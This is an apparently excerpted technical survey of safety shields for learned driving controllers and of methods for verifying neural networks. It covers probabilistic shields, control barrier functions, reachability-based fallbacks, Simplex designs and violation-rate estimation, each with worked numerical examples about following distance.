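A shield that tolerates no risk needs at least one action that is certain to be safe. If the model allows the brakes to fail at any moment, almost no state of a moving car has such an action, and the shield blocks every action in the states that lack one. But a model in which brakes never fail is too optimistic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced a shield for such uncertain situations that uses probabilities instead of an opponent.

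Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a collision within the remaining h − 1 steps that the car can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk does not exceed a chosen limit. Suppose the lead car has a 2 percent chance of braking hard in the next second. If it brakes hard, even the ego car's best response leaves a 50 percent chance of a collision; otherwise the ego car can avoid one. The risk of the action is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent.

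The definition looks only a fixed number of steps ahead because, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, an event with even a tiny probability at every step is certain to happen eventually. It also assumes that the car behaves as safely as possible after the action, and this assumption causes a problem. Their example has four steps, here retold as four junctions. At each one, the car can wait without risk or pull out at once with a 10 percent risk of a collision. The designer wants the total risk to stay at or below 10 percent, so the car may pull out early once. Könighofer and colleagues discuss three possible rules:

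| Rule | May the car pull out again after doing so once? | Highest total risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow an action if safe behaviour afterwards would keep the risk within the limit | Yes | 34.4% | The total can exceed the limit |
| Also count risks already taken | No | 10% | Hard to compute, and often too cautious |
| Never allow the risky action | No, nor the first time | 0% | In other models, may leave no action at all |

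The 34.4 percent is 1 − 0.9⁴. At each junction, the shield's calculation relies on the fact that the car could still wait at all the later ones, but nothing makes the car wait. Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless prefer this rule because it is closest to the shield without risk, which permits every action that leaves a safe continuation. They also object that counting past risks blocks an action because of dangers the car has already survived.

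The effect is still considerable when the risks are much smaller. With a limit of one in a million per decision, a car that decides once a second and takes the full allowed risk each time has a collision probability of about 0.36 percent per hour.

When the safety limit lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent, a shield must keep every controller within the limit and must not change the actions of a controller that already stays within it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that meeting both requirements is not always possible. The proof uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. For any such limit, the paper constructs an MDP with only five states in which no shield can do both.

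For the proof, suppose that the limit on total risk is 50 percent and that a coin toss sends the car to either a left or a right junction. Waiting is safe at both junctions, and pulling out always causes a collision. A controller that pulls out only at the left junction, or only at the right, has a total risk of 50 percent, which is within the limit. A shield that leaves both of these controllers alone must allow pulling out at either junction, so it also allows a third controller that pulls out at both and always crashes. The shield cannot distinguish the three controllers because it receives only the action for the junction that the car has reached.

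This result affects all three rules in the table. Heck and colleagues show that shields that judge each action separately by how much it increases the risk can let the total exceed the limit. To count past risks, they define an "optimistic" shield that adds up the avoidable risk along the car's route, weighted by the probability of getting that far. In the example with four junctions, pulling out once adds 10 percent to the total, and pulling out again would add 0.9 × 10 percent, so the shield blocks the second attempt. With this shield, the total stays within the limit if the controller does not choose at random. In the coin-toss example, pulling out adds 50 percent on either side, so the shield allows both and the guarantee fails.

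The most cautious of Heck and colleagues' new designs, the "pessimistic" shield, assumes that the controller would take every risk elsewhere, so it always keeps the total risk within the limit. In the four-junction example, it lets the car pull out only at the last junction, after waiting at the first three. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk, so allowing some avoidable risk brought no practical benefit.

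A better compromise is to decide in advance which risks the controller may take, for example by allowing the car to pull out at the left junction but never at the right. Heck and colleagues prove that every model has a shield of this kind that is maximal, meaning that permitting anything more would break the limit. They have no general algorithm for finding it, but they can approximate it by going through recorded decisions and permitting each one only if the worst possible total risk stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the decisions, because an unimportant early one may use up the permitted risk.

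They tested the method on a simulated parcel-delivery drone, with a limit of 20 percent on the probability of a crash. An agent trained without regard to safety crashed with a probability of 24 percent. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk permitted 21 percent of the agent's actions. The shield built from recorded decisions permitted 66 percent and kept the crash probability at 20 percent. A shield that judged each action separately permitted every action, so the crash probability stayed at 24 percent. The tests used small grids, but they show that judging actions separately also fails outside specially constructed examples.

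The shield by Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues, described in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), has no fixed limit and makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them. In the article's driving example, the network would accelerate with a probability of 50 percent. The sensors detect an obstacle ahead with 80 percent confidence, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash in 90 percent of cases, so accelerating is safe with a probability of only 28 percent. The average probability of safety over all the network's actions is 59.2 percent. The shield multiplies the probability of accelerating by 0.28/0.592, which reduces it to 24 percent. With the article's figures for the other actions, the overall crash probability falls from 41 to 24 percent. This method makes good use of uncertain sensor data, but it does not meet the first requirement for a shield, because the car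 still accelerates towards a probable obstacle about one time in four.

### Tools for building shields

Designers no longer have to program the backward computation themselves. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that builds on their earlier tool Tempest. The user supplies a safety property, a risk limit and a model, which can include both chance events and opponents. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts, and the resulting shield can work before or after the agent chooses an action. Because TempestPy applies the limit to each action separately, risk can still accumulate over successive actions whenever the limit is above zero.

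Georgescu and colleagues use another tool, Spectra, which computes shields from logical rules without probabilities. Their rules state what the shield assumes about its surroundings. A separate program checks these assumptions during operation and, if one fails, revises the rules and computes a new shield. They tested this on a simulated mine pump and an Atari game.

The user still has to write the model. TempestPy can generate models automatically for a collection of simple grid worlds, but not for traffic. The user must also write a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model. For the ego car on the 5-metre grid, this function would have to round the distance down, the ego car's speed up and the lead car's speed down. Otherwise, the shield might approve an action that is unsafe at the true values.

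The number of states limits what such tools can do. Each car added to the grid with 2,009 states has its own gap and speed, which multiplies the total by 41 × 7 = 287. One more car gives about 577,000 states, and two more give about 165 million. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states, but TempestPy stores every state individually, so Pranger and Könighofer describe it as restricted to small models. Finer control adds to the problem, because a real car can brake and steer by any amount within its limits, while the grid has only one strength of braking and no steering.

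## Shields for continuous steering and braking

At 60 metres and 30 m/s, the ego car with three actions can stay safe only by braking at 5 m/s². A car that can brake by any amount has many safe choices, because under the same assumptions, braking at about 1.4 m/s² for one cycle is enough to keep it in the safe set. No table can list every possible distance, speed and braking strength, so a shield for continuous controls has to calculate safe controls while the car drives. It can limit how fast the safety margin shrinks, keep a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve, or hand the car over to a simpler controller.

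### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function expresses the safety margin as a number h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require the control to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge. If the inequality always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), where h(0) is the starting margin and t is the time elapsed. This lower limit approaches zero but never reaches it, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays there.

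For the ego car, the condition for a safe following distance supplies the function:

h = d − L − v_e²/(2b) + v_o²/(2B).

With both cars at 30 m/s and 60 metres apart, h is 60 − 38.75 = 21.25 metres. Three things change it. The distance changes at the rate v_o − v_e. If the ego car accelerates at a, its braking distance grows at the rate v_e a/b. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can, its stopping distance shrinks at the rate v_o. Together, in this worst case,

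ḣ = −v_e(1 + a/b).

The inequality then becomes a limit on the ego car's acceleration:

a ≤ b(γh/v_e − 1).

With γ = 1 per second, the limit is 5 × (21.25/30 − 1) = −1.46 m/s², so the car must brake at 1.46 m/s² or more. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the limit is −5 m/s², which is the braking the ego car can guarantee. A permitted control therefore exists everywhere in the safe set. Some older barrier methods did not let the margin shrink at all, a condition Ames and colleagues reject as too restrictive. In this example, it would force the ego car to brake at 5 m/s² at every distance.

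The shield then looks for the permitted control closest to the network's proposal:

minimise (a − a_proposed)², subject to a ≤ −1.46.

If the network proposes to keep speed, the shield brakes at 1.46 m/s² instead. It leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. Adding steering gives the problem a second unknown, but it remains a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly, as long as the controls enter the equations of motion linearly. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) uses the common name "safety filter" for this kind of shield.

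Suppose the lead car does not brake after all, and the network keeps proposing constant speed. A filter that updates continuously brakes more and more gently for about two seconds, until the ego car has slowed to 29 m/s and may hold that speed. A shield that brakes at 5 m/s² for one cycle slows the car to 25 m/s.

The constant γ has to suit the length of the control cycle. With γ = 2, the formula would let the ego car accelerate at up to 2.08 m/s² at 60 metres. That is safe if the filter can correct the control a moment later, but if the car holds this acceleration for a full second, it uses up 44 metres of margin when it has only 21.25. Even γ = 1 is slightly too large for a one-second cycle, because it permits accelerating at 3 m/s² from 86.75 metres, whereas the table of thresholds requires 89.15.

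Finding a suitable h is harder than using one. Even the bumper-to-bumper gap is unsuitable, because its rate of change is the difference between the two speeds and does not include the ego car's acceleration. The inequality therefore gives the shield nothing to adjust. For margins that are not valid barrier functions, *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) uses an extended safe set. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of shields with hard guarantees, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) name the search for h as a drawback of the method, especially when obstacles move.

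### ShieldNN

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, used a barrier function to build a second neural network that corrects the first one's steering. Their car model, the kinematic bicycle model, has one front wheel and one rear wheel and always moves where the wheels point. The obstacle is a circle that stands still. For a car at distance r from its centre, they use

h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/r̄ − 1/r.

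The angle ξ is 0° when the car points directly away from the obstacle and 180° when it points straight at it. The radius r̄ is the minimum distance the car must keep, and σ, between 0 and 1, determines how much more room it needs when it points towards the obstacle. The experiments used an r̄ of 4 metres and a σ of 0.48, which puts the edge of the safe set 4 metres from the obstacle's centre for a car driving away, 4.65 metres for one driving past and 7.7 metres for one heading straight for it.

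A verification program checks whether at least one safe steering angle exists for every ξ. If so, a second program builds the correcting network, which leaves a steering angle within the safe range unchanged and moves any other angle to the nearest end of its approximation of that range. The guarantee holds for any driving network, provided the car starts in the safe set and moves as the model predicts.

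Ferlez and colleagues keep the correcting network simple by calculating the steering limits at the edge of the safe set and applying them at every greater distance. This is safe, but it allows fewer steering choices than limits calculated for each distance would. The function h also leaves out speed, so the filter can only steer, not brake.

They tested the filter in the CARLA simulator, on a curved road with pedestrians standing at random places. Each of three driving networks, trained under different conditions, drove 200 test runs with the filter and 200 without it.

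| Training | Obstacle hit rate without the filter | Obstacle hit rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% |

The network trained with the filter earned 28 percent more reward during training than the one trained with obstacles but no filter. But once the researchers removed the filter, the first network hit obstacles about five times as often. This supports the advice to keep a shield active after training.

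Ferlez and colleagues attribute the few remaining collisions to differences between their model and CARLA's physics. The model does allow unrealistically sharp turns at speed. At full lock, its car turns in a circle of 4.5 metres radius, which at the experiments' target speed of 40 km/h would require about three times the sideways grip of ordinary tyres.

The filter also made the car hit the kerb more often. By the end of training with obstacles, the car hit it in 30 percent of runs with the filter, compared with 8 percent without. The filter steers the car away from pedestrians, but its safety property does not mention kerbs. On a real road, the same behaviour could take a car into oncoming traffic.

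Later work applies barrier functions to moving traffic. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* uses them for cruise control, and *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* adds a filter to a controller that smooths traffic flow but is not necessarily safe by itself. Designers can also derive barrier functions from a map of a neural network's unsafe regions.

### Keeping a verified way out

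A shield can calculate where all road users might be over the next few seconds, instead of summarising safety in one number as a barrier function does. A car's reachable set contains all the states it could be in at a later time, given the uncertainties. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, count a manoeuvre as safe if the space the automated car may occupy never overlaps with the space other road users may occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives with a full-size automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

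Such a calculation ends after a few seconds, and a plan without collisions until then may still leave the car in a dangerous state. The remedy is to require a safe ending for every plan, such as a standstill where no one is entitled to hit the car. In each cycle the shield goes through these steps:

1. Take the planner's new trajectory and keep only the part the car will drive before the next check.
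2. Calculate the reachable sets of all other road users.
3. Look for a fallback manoeuvre that starts where this first part ends and brings the car to a safe state.
4. If neither the first part nor the fallback can meet another road user, accept the plan and store its fallback.
5. Otherwise, carry out the fallback stored in the previous cycle.

A car that starts with a verified fallback always has one, because it keeps each fallback until it has found another verified one. This guarantee requires that other road users stay within the assumed limits and that the car can follow its fallback.

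In the running example, the lead car is 60 metres ahead and needs at least 56.25 metres to stop, so its centre will stop at least 116.25 metres from the ego car's present position. The ego car's centre must therefore stop within 111.25 metres. The network's plan is to keep speed for one second. The best fallback after that would stop the car at 30 + 90 = 120 metres, so the shield rejects the plan. If the planner's output is instead to brake at 2 m/s² for one second, the car can stop at 107.4 metres, and the shield accepts.

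If the lead car has kept its speed during that second, the cars are now 61 metres apart and the ego car is travelling at 28 m/s. The ego car must be able to stop within 112.25 metres. Another second at constant speed followed by full braking would take 106.4 metres, so the shield now allows the constant speed that it rejected a second earlier.

A real car's planner cannot be verified in advance for every possible traffic situation. Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are too many situations to check even when similar ones are grouped, so they verify each planned trajectory during the drive. With Stefanie Manzinger, they published a version of this approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to the Technical University of Munich's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looks three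 to six seconds ahead and considers every movement that traffic rules allow other road users. The car may follow a route only if no collision is foreseeable and an emergency manoeuvre is available.

To save time, the software replaces real cars and pedestrians with simpler models that can move more freely. The models' reachable sets include everything the real road users could do and some things they could not, so the simplification leaves the car less room on the road but does not make it less safe. The researchers tested the software in simulations built from data they recorded on drives in Munich. Althoff reported that it prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not worsen its driving.

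The restriction to lawful movements matters as much as the assumed braking limit did for the following distance. Krasowski and colleagues call the resulting property legal safety because unavoidable collisions that others cause do not count as the car's failure. The approach resembles RSS, but the fallback can be any manoeuvre that passes the check, including a lane change.

### Reachable sets for learned controllers

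Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation from the same university, applies this kind of check to reinforcement learning. Verifying the trained network in advance would involve the same impractical number of traffic situations and would have to be repeated after each further training step. A check at each time step needs only the current situation and works with any version of the network. The dissertation includes studies of lane changes and urban driving. In its experiments, agents with such a check typically learned at least as fast as agents whose only safety signal was the reward.

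Physical tests with learned controllers are on a smaller scale. Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) tested a reachability-based shield in simulated highway driving and on a physical F1TENTH, a small research car. The F1TENTH test shows that the calculation can run in real time on hardware, but in much simpler surroundings than a road.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shielding method that relaxes the need for an exact model. The method learns the system's behaviour from data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The shield accepts a learned action only if a backup controller could then, with a probability of at least 1 − ε_t, return the system within N steps to a set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely. Here t is the current step, and the values ε_t add up to the total risk the designer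 accepts. With a total of 1 percent over 1,000 steps, for example, each step may carry a risk of 0.001 percent.

Dividing the total allowed risk among the steps in advance avoids the accumulation of risk that occurs in probabilistic shields with a fixed limit per action. However, the limit at each step becomes very strict when the drive is long. The designer must also supply the backup controller and its safe set at the start. The method was tested on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, so its performance in traffic is unknown.

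### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design is older than learned driving. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that no one has verified, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in command. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

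The difficult part is the switching rule. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can still prevent a collision. The monitor leaves the learned controller in command only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R,

where Reach(x, T) contains every state the car could reach from its present state x before the next check, T seconds later. Classic Simplex treats the learned controller as a black box, so the monitor must allow for the worst thing it could do. At 30 m/s it would therefore switch to braking below 89.15 metres, just like the simple RSS shield, even if the network only wanted to keep its speed.

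Designers must also decide when to switch back. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in command permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network. Returning it too early may cause rapid switching, but waiting can slow the vehicle. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a learned controller had to stay close to a path. The Simplex design kept the deviation below 0.9 metres, but it had to wait 12.45 seconds before switching back, so the safe controller was in command for long periods, and the average speed fell. The researchers also ran the system on a Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot.

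*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapts the design to cars under the name Simplex-Drive. A network trained by reinforcement learning does the normal driving. The safe controller uses velocity obstacles, which are the sets of velocities that would make the ego car collide with another road user. A verified unit switches between the two controllers, and the paper gives a formal proof that the whole design is correct.

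In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, Simplex-Drive kept the car safe throughout, even when the network's actions would have led it out of the safe states, and it did not reduce control performance. *Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* (2022) also combines a Simplex design for lane changes with a correctness proof and highway simulations.

The safety guarantee holds only if the other cars behave as the proof assumes. The basic velocity-obstacle method assumes that they keep their current velocities. Under that assumption, two cars at the same speed in one lane are never on a collision course, however small the gap. To rule out a collision when the car ahead brakes suddenly, the proof also needs a limit on how that car can change its speed.

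A designer can also use more than one safe controller. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) places two behind the main one, both based on RSS. It proves safety and reaching a goal under one set of assumptions about the surroundings, and only safety under another. If the backup designed to reach the goal can no longer guarantee doing so, the car still has one that avoids collisions.

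Avoiding collisions does not ensure that the car completes its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or run out of its travel budget. The car completed about 44 percent of its missions, whether it had no safeguard or a Simplex monitor for collisions. A monitor that also predicted whether the rest of the mission was still possible raised the figure to 73 percent.

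### Replace, choose or project

These designs differ in how they decide what is safe. Designers must also choose how a shield handles unsafe actions, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and uses a safe action instead, such as a fixed fallback or a random choice from the safe ones. Masking lets the network choose only among safe actions, as a pre-shield does. Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal.

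Masking a continuous control is less obvious than removing unsafe actions from a list. Krasowski and colleagues suggest rescaling the network's whole output range to fit the safe range. Suppose the ego car's network can output anything from −5 to 3 m/s², and the barrier function allows −5 to −1.46 m/s². An output of 0 lies five eighths of the way along the full range, so the shield replaces it with the value five eighths of the way along the safe range, which is −2.79 m/s².

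| Method | Result at 60 metres if the network proposes constant speed | What the shield must compute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Whether the proposal is safe | Abrupt changes |
| Projection | Brakes at 1.46 m/s² | The nearest safe action | Keeps the car close to the edge of the safe set |
| Masking by rescaling | Brakes at 2.79 m/s² | The whole safe range | Works only for safe ranges of a simple shape |

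The suggested version of masking requires both ranges to have the same midpoint, so it would fail in this example. The midpoint of the full range is −1 m/s², which is not safe at 60 metres.

Projection gives the smoothest ride, but it performed worse in experiments. Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe, and replacement earned the highest reward on average. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, projection often left almost no safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the optimisation problem without a solution, so projection still needed a fallback. The researchers recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a similar formulation.

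Neither task measures passenger comfort, so this ranking may not carry over to cars. The main comparison also replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The ego car could therefore brake at 2 m/s² in one cycle and 5 m/s² in the next.

The few driving studies that compare masking with projection have mixed results. The survey cites a study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues in which the controller learned slightly faster with masking. It also cites a 2022 driving study by Wang in which the controller reached the goal less often with masking, but masking limited it to three actions, while projection allowed the full range.

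The choice of method also affects what the network should learn from an override. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action carried out. In the drone experiments, this helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, probably because a replacement action can be very different from anything the network would have chosen. Penalizing each unsafe proposal worked best with both methods.

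A network can also learn to depend less on its shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested two shields in CARLA on a straight road, with and without other vehicles. One shield added invented experiences to the training data, and the other changed the training objective. Neither of the networks trained with these shields had a collision during or after training, and both learned to stop proposing unsafe actions, unlike the network trained with ShieldNN.

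A shield that intervenes only at the last moment may make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe set, and a fixed fallback ignores the agent's goal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses these problems with a shield that checks several steps ahead. If the shield predicts an unsafe action, it simulates possible continuations with the shield active, and the agent chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. The experiments used only grid worlds, where even a short look ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path.

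## What verification of a network returns, from yes or no to a map of unsafe regions

Suppose a neural network drives the ego car behind a lead car, and both travel at 30 m/s. The network brakes when the gap is less than 55 metres, maintains speed when it is between 55 and 95 metres, and accelerates when it is larger. At 30 m/s, maintaining speed is safe only when the gap exceeds 68.75 metres, so the network chooses an unsafe action for gaps from 55 to 68.75 metres. A verifier can find this mistake, but the kind of answer it returns determines how much an engineer learns about it.

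| Kind of answer | Answer for the example network |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes, it chooses an unsafe action somewhere between 38.75 and 200 metres |
| Counterexample | It keeps speed at 60 metres |
| Violation rate | It chooses an unsafe action on 8.5 percent of that range |
| List of regions | The unsafe distances run from 55 to 68.75 metres |
| Reachable set of the closed loop | All distances and speeds that may occur over the next few seconds |

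The first four answers concern a single decision of the network. The last follows the network and both cars through many control cycles.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The question is whether some input x satisfies P while the network's output for it satisfies Q:

∃x: P(x) and Q(N(x)).

Q usually describes the bad behaviour, so "no" means that the safety property holds for every input that satisfies P.

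For the ego car, P could require a distance between 38.75 and 200 metres and a speed of 30 m/s for both cars. Q is harder to write because it refers only to the output, and whether an action is safe depends on the distance. The engineer can get around this by checking whether any action scores higher than "brake" between 38.75 and 68.75 metres, and whether "accelerate" scores highest between 68.75 and 89.15 metres. Beyond 89.15 metres every action is safe, so no check is needed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes another solution, which is to add connections that carry the inputs through to the output, where Q can refer to them. If the speeds also vary, the thresholds contain squares of the speeds and the condition is no longer linear, as in the highway study by Prebet and colleagues.

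Verification is hard because a network's neurons can be on or off in so many combinations. Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Each neuron is therefore either off, with output 0, or on, passing z along unchanged. If the on-off pattern were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear function and the question would be easy. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but no known algorithm can find one, or rule one out, in reasonable time for every network.

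### How a verifier bounds and splits

In practice, verifiers avoid most of the patterns by calculating bounds on the output for a whole set of inputs at once. Suppose the example network's score for "keep speed" minus its score for "brake" is

g(d) = 2·max(0, d − 35) − max(0, d − 15),

where d is the distance in metres. Beyond 35 metres both neurons are on and g equals d − 55, so the network prefers keeping speed once the distance exceeds 55 metres.

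To prove that "brake" wins everywhere between 40 and 48 metres, a verifier can propagate the interval through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 5 and 13, and the second's between 25 and 33, so g lies between 2·5 − 33 = −23 and 2·13 − 25 = 1. The upper bound is positive, so the proof fails, even though g actually ranges only from −15 to −7. The bound is too loose because it combines the first neuron's value at 48 metres with the second neuron's value at 40 metres.

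Splitting the interval solves the problem. Between 40 and 44 metres the same calculation gives −19 to −7, and between 44 and 48 metres it gives −15 to −3. Both upper bounds are negative, so the network brakes throughout the interval. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called ProVe that works this way. It keeps splitting until it can decide about each piece or the pieces reach a chosen minimum size.

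A verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. Instead of two numbers per neuron, it can keep two linear functions of the input, one above the neuron's output and one below it. In the example, this immediately shows that both neurons depend on the same distance and that their combination is d − 55. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on combining this method with systematic splitting and running it on graphics processors. Some tools also split on neurons, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, can split the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

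A counterexample is easy to check, but a report that no violation exists requires trust in the verifier. The competition therefore requires any tool that reports a violation to supply the input, which the organisers run through the network. Rounding complicated this check in 2025, because some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another. Under the strict rule, which allowed no tolerance, three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. When the organisers also accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, five did.

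### Counting the unsafe inputs

Two networks may both fail verification although one errs only in a tiny area around the counterexample and the other errs in many places. To distinguish them, Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate,

VR = (size of the set of inputs that satisfy P and lead to Q) / (size of the set of inputs that satisfy P).

For the ego car, the unsafe stretch is 13.75 metres long and the whole range 161.25 metres, which gives 8.5 percent. An engineer who does not know where the stretch lies can compute the rate with any verifier that always reaches a correct yes or no. The algorithm starts with the whole input set and repeats three steps:

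1. Ask whether the set contains an unsafe input. If not, mark it safe.
2. Ask whether it contains a safe input. If not, mark it unsafe.
3. If it contains both, cut it in half and start again with each half.

At the end, the sizes of the unsafe pieces add up to the size of the unsafe set. For the ego car, the first cut is at 119.4 metres. The upper half is safe, because the network accelerates there and accelerating is allowed. The lower half contains both kinds of input, so the algorithm cuts it at 79.1 metres, and so on:

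| Round of cuts | Pieces still mixed (metres) | Unsafe stretch found so far (metres) | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.75–119.4 | none | 0 and 50% |
| 2 | 38.75–79.1 | none | 0 and 25% |
| 3 | 38.75–58.9 and 58.9–79.1 | none | 0 and 25% |
| 4 | 48.8–58.9 and 58.9–69.0 | none | 0 and 12.5% |
| 5 | 53.9–58.9 and 63.9–69.0 | 58.9–63.9 | 3.1 and 9.4% |
| 6 | 53.9–56.4 and 66.5–69.0 | 56.4–66.5 | 6.3 and 9.4% |

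After six rounds the algorithm has made only nine cuts. Two more rounds narrow the rate to between 8.2 and 9.0 percent. The algorithm needs few cuts because at most two pieces at a time contain both safe and unsafe points, one at each end of the unsafe stretch. With two inputs, the boundary of the unsafe set is a curve, and halving the width of the pieces roughly doubles the number that lie on it. With five inputs, each halving multiplies that number by about 16.

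The growth comes from the problem itself rather than from this particular algorithm. Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. They use the 2017 proof, which turns a logical formula into a network. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so a fast way to count unsafe inputs would also be a fast way to count the formula's solutions. In their experiments, the exact count took more than three hours for small networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

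Their faster method, CountingProVe, counts unsafe inputs exactly in a small part of the input set and extrapolates to the whole. It samples some unsafe inputs, cuts the set at their median along one input dimension and keeps one side at random. After s such cuts, the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. To estimate the violation rate for the whole set, the method multiplies the rate in that part by the part's share of the original volume and by 2ˢ. Each random choice keeps any given unsafe input with probability one half, so the estimate is correct on average even if the cuts divide the unsafe inputs unevenly.

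A single estimate may still be far too high, so the method divides each estimate by 2^β, for a chosen β above zero, and keeps the lowest result of t runs. The probability that this result exceeds the true rate is at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the probability is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate with the same confidence.

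The researchers tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose 45 networks are a standard test for verifiers. One property requires that a network never rank "clear of conflict" as its worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property fails for 34 of the networks. For one of them, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours, while the exact method reached the 24-hour limit without finishing. Corsi, Amir and colleagues found CountingProVe's estimates poor for rates below about 1 percent, and they also ran an exact analysis in those cases.

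### Listing the regions

A shield designer can't work out from a violation rate of 8.5 percent at which distances the shield should intervene. For that, the designer needs enumeration, a list of all the safe or unsafe regions. The exact splitting algorithm produces this list as a by-product, but only for very small networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that enumeration is at least as hard as counting, because adding up the regions on a complete list gives the count. Enumeration is therefore #P-hard.

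An alternative, ε-ProVe, also splits the input space into boxes but tests them with random samples instead of a verifier's proof. Each box has a lower and an upper limit for every input variable. The program draws n random points from a box and runs the network on all of them. If every output is safe, the box goes on the safe list, and if every output is unsafe, it goes on the unsafe list. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half and tests each half. It stops splitting when a box's sides reach length ε, and boxes that still have mixed results go on neither list.

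Samples without a violation do not prove that a box contains none, but they limit how much of it can be unsafe. If a share R of the box is safe, the probability that n independent samples all miss the unsafe part is Rⁿ. The confidence α that at least a share R is safe is therefore

α = 1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 99.5 percent and α = 99 percent, n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.995) = 918.7. So if 919 samples contain no violation, we can conclude with 99 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of the box is safe. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size or number of inputs. Between 38.75 and 48.8 metres, the result still allows for about 5 centimetres of unsafe distances.

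A list with many boxes needs more samples per box. If each of 10,000 boxes has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, up to 100 errors are to be expected. For all m boxes to be right at once with confidence α, ε-ProVe needs

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

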